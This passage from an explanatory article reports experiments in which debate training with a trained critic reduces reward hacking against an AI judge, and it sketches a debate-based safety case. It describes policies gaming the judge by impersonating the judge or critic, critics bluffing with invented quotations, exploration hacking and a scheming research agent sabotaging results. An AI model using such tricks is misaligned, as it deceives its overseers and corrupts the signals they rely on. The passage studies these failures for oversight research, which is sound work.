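where the letters stand for the four outcomes defined earlier. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is correct, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. The researchers count a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking.

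In an invented example, a policy gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right both before and after training:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 630 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| After training | 690 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The reward rises by 27 points although the policy is no better at mathematics. The fall in MCC reveals the problem, but calculating MCC requires an answer key.

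On the validation problems, the two main conditions developed as follows:

| Over the course of training | A | AB |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | Keeps rising | Rises more moderately |
| Judge's MCC | Falls steadily | Stays stable for much longer |
| Policy's accuracy | Peaks early, then falls | Peaks later and stays near its peak |
| Peak accuracy | 72.6% | 74.7% |

With the verifiable reward, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. Debate training therefore recovered

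(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key.

The uplift at the peak is only about two points, and the researchers consider the later stability more important. Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so training in condition A would continue past the peak while the reward still appeared to show progress.

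Checking the reward on new problems would not reveal the fall either. When the judge supplied the reward, training and validation rewards stayed much closer together than they did with the verifiable reward. In a further run on a fifth of the training problems, what the policy learned about convincing the judge also generalized better than what it learned about solving problems. The researchers suggest that exploiting one weakness in a judge may work on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

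The proposer in condition A learned blatant tricks, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, writing in an authoritative tone, and declaring some problems flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In condition AB, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but by late training it did not impersonate the judge or critic or write in an authoritative tone.

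### How firm the two points are

The researchers pooled three training runs of A and four of AB, but had only one run with the verifiable reward. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower bound they report, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap instead of 45%. They give a 99.87% probability that AB has the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

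Training speed also differed. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, to a quarter. Also, only half of each batch trained the proposer. The policy in AB therefore changed more slowly, which may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. Training A equally slowly would separate the effect of the critic from that of training speed.

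Debate also needed a limit on the length of critiques to work. Without one, the critic won on almost all problems by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this and gave similar peak accuracy. The researchers think a critic trained without such restrictions will probably exploit the judge by default, but they worry that short critiques leave no room to explain subtle errors.

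### The missing second turn

The study had no separate consultancy condition, but condition A is close to the experiment Roger asked for, open consultancy with a trained adviser. He argued that such an adviser learns to defend correct answers when those answers have the more convincing case. The results fit this argument up to the peak in accuracy, where the policy was six points more accurate than the judge working alone. After the peak, accuracy fell as the reward rose, so the most convincing case was increasingly often for a wrong answer.

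The missing control is a consultant with a second turn, in which the proposer adds to its defence without having seen a critique. AB gives the judge more text than A does, and the extra text comes from a stronger model's second pass at the problem. A trained two-turn consultant would show whether any second contribution protects the judge or only one from an opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* is the only close precedent. It reports that, on hidden passages, trained debaters raised the judge's accuracy and trained consultants did not. However, the experimenters assigned the answers and measured the judge instead of the policy.

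The DeepMind researchers also tried two format changes to protect the judge without a critic, but neither produced debate's benefit. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and the policy learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it learned to exploit ordinary verdicts. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

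They also tried critics that did not learn, found in preliminary runs that these did no better than A, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. However, their paper also cites contrary evidence from a 2026 experiment by Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by sampling several outputs and keeping the best. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic through self-play added little. Picking the best of a few samples cannot produce behaviour that the original model almost never shows, so the experiment may miss tricks that a proposer would learn over long training and a fixed critic would fail to catch.

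### Extra turns for a weaker judge

In a second experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

With the weakened judge, ABA kept the judge's MCC most stable, followed by AB and then A, and the policy's accuracy ranked in the same order. The policy trained with ABA under this judge reached nearly the same accuracy as the one trained with AB under the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal in ABA had no advantage.

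This differs from the result for prompted models, where Elasky and colleagues found that speeches after the critic's opening added nothing measurable, even with their weakest judge. A likely reason is that the trained critics gave the proposer more to rebut. Under the weakened judge, the critic in AB learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution, claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and using bold type and capitals for emphasis. A rebuttal lets the proposer point to what it actually wrote. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments was untrained and free to agree with the answer, so it probably left the proposer less to correct.

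The rebuttal also gives the proposer the last word, which it learned to misuse by making accusations against the critic and, like the critic, writing in capitals. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than in AB. The researchers regard this as evidence for longer debates, but only tentative evidence, because neither player's later turns were what they had hoped for.

### Critics that exploit the judge

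*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models in a similar way and found more exploitation. They trained Qwen3-30B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a weaker model as judge. They compared several forms of debate with two baselines, training a proposer without a critic and training on the answer key. The proposer became more accurate under debate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticisms.

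The two findings are compatible if right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. A critic that attacks every answer will make the judge reject many right ones, but the proposer still gains by being right if the attacks succeed more often against wrong answers.

The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues partly to the problems used. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of MATH and judge the solutions, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to leave room for improvement. The word limits on critiques in the DeepMind study may matter as much. An experiment that varied the word limits and problem difficulty separately would show which matters more.

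The critic's instructions hardly affected what it learned. One set told it to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics given either set attacked and nitpicked in the same way, because they earned a reward only when the judge rejected the answer. Training critics this way partly addresses Michael's objection that experiments with prompted critics lack an adversary, since the reward gives the critic an incentive to deceive.

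The effect of telling the proposer to give wrong answers also faded during training. Its accuracy started much lower but rose to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might not stop as easily as one that had only been instructed to deceive.

They also used the answer key to train critics against a fixed proposer. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well. A critic that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was erratic or resistant to changing its decision. In the experiments with prompted models, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers. But in these training experiments, a critic could learn to classify answers well and still have trouble using that ability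 to improve the judge's verdicts.

### What a safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a report before the developers reset the system. Their argument has four main claims:

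| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by playing differently | Proof that models with realistic computing power can play this well, signs that training has converged, and assurance that the models are not holding back |
| At that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases | A protocol in which false arguments lose, and judges without serious systematic errors |
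| The error rate stays low after deployment | Continued training on the agent's actual work |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions successful sabotage would take |

A gain in judge accuracy on a fixed set of debates supports only part of the second claim. For the first claim, developers would have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues suggest training the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that is evidence that the proposer is not exploration hacking.

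The DeepMind study included a weaker check that paired proposers and critics from slightly earlier and later points in training. Win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of the run, so the two sides had probably stopped improving against each other. They could still have settled into a poor equilibrium. The researchers cannot explain why accuracy levelled off below the level reached with the answer key.

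The second claim also fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with feasible computation. To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues rely on prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. The theory behind the protocol may not be enough to make it work in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to use it on long reasoning tasks and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

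A judge's accuracy also does not distinguish random errors from systematic ones. In its edited version of the sketch, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects random errors to average out over training, leaving only systematic errors as a concern. Two judges who are both right 80% of the time could therefore produce very different policies if one errs at random and the other always believes a particular kind of false argument. UK AISI suggests checking human judges in trial debates on subjects with known answers, but warns that the results may not carry over to subjects where the answers are unknown.

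The last two claims depend on the error rate itself, not on an improvement over a control. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and sabotage requires 20 bad ones. If errors are independent and occur in 0.5% of actions, the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million. At a 1% error rate, the chance is about 0.3%. A scheming agent would not spread its errors at random, so the sketch assumes that every error does the worst possible damage. It also counts any incorrect answer as an error, and the debate-trained policy in the DeepMind study still got about a quarter of its validation problems wrong. Buhl and colleagues do not think existing techniques can support a strong argument of this kind.
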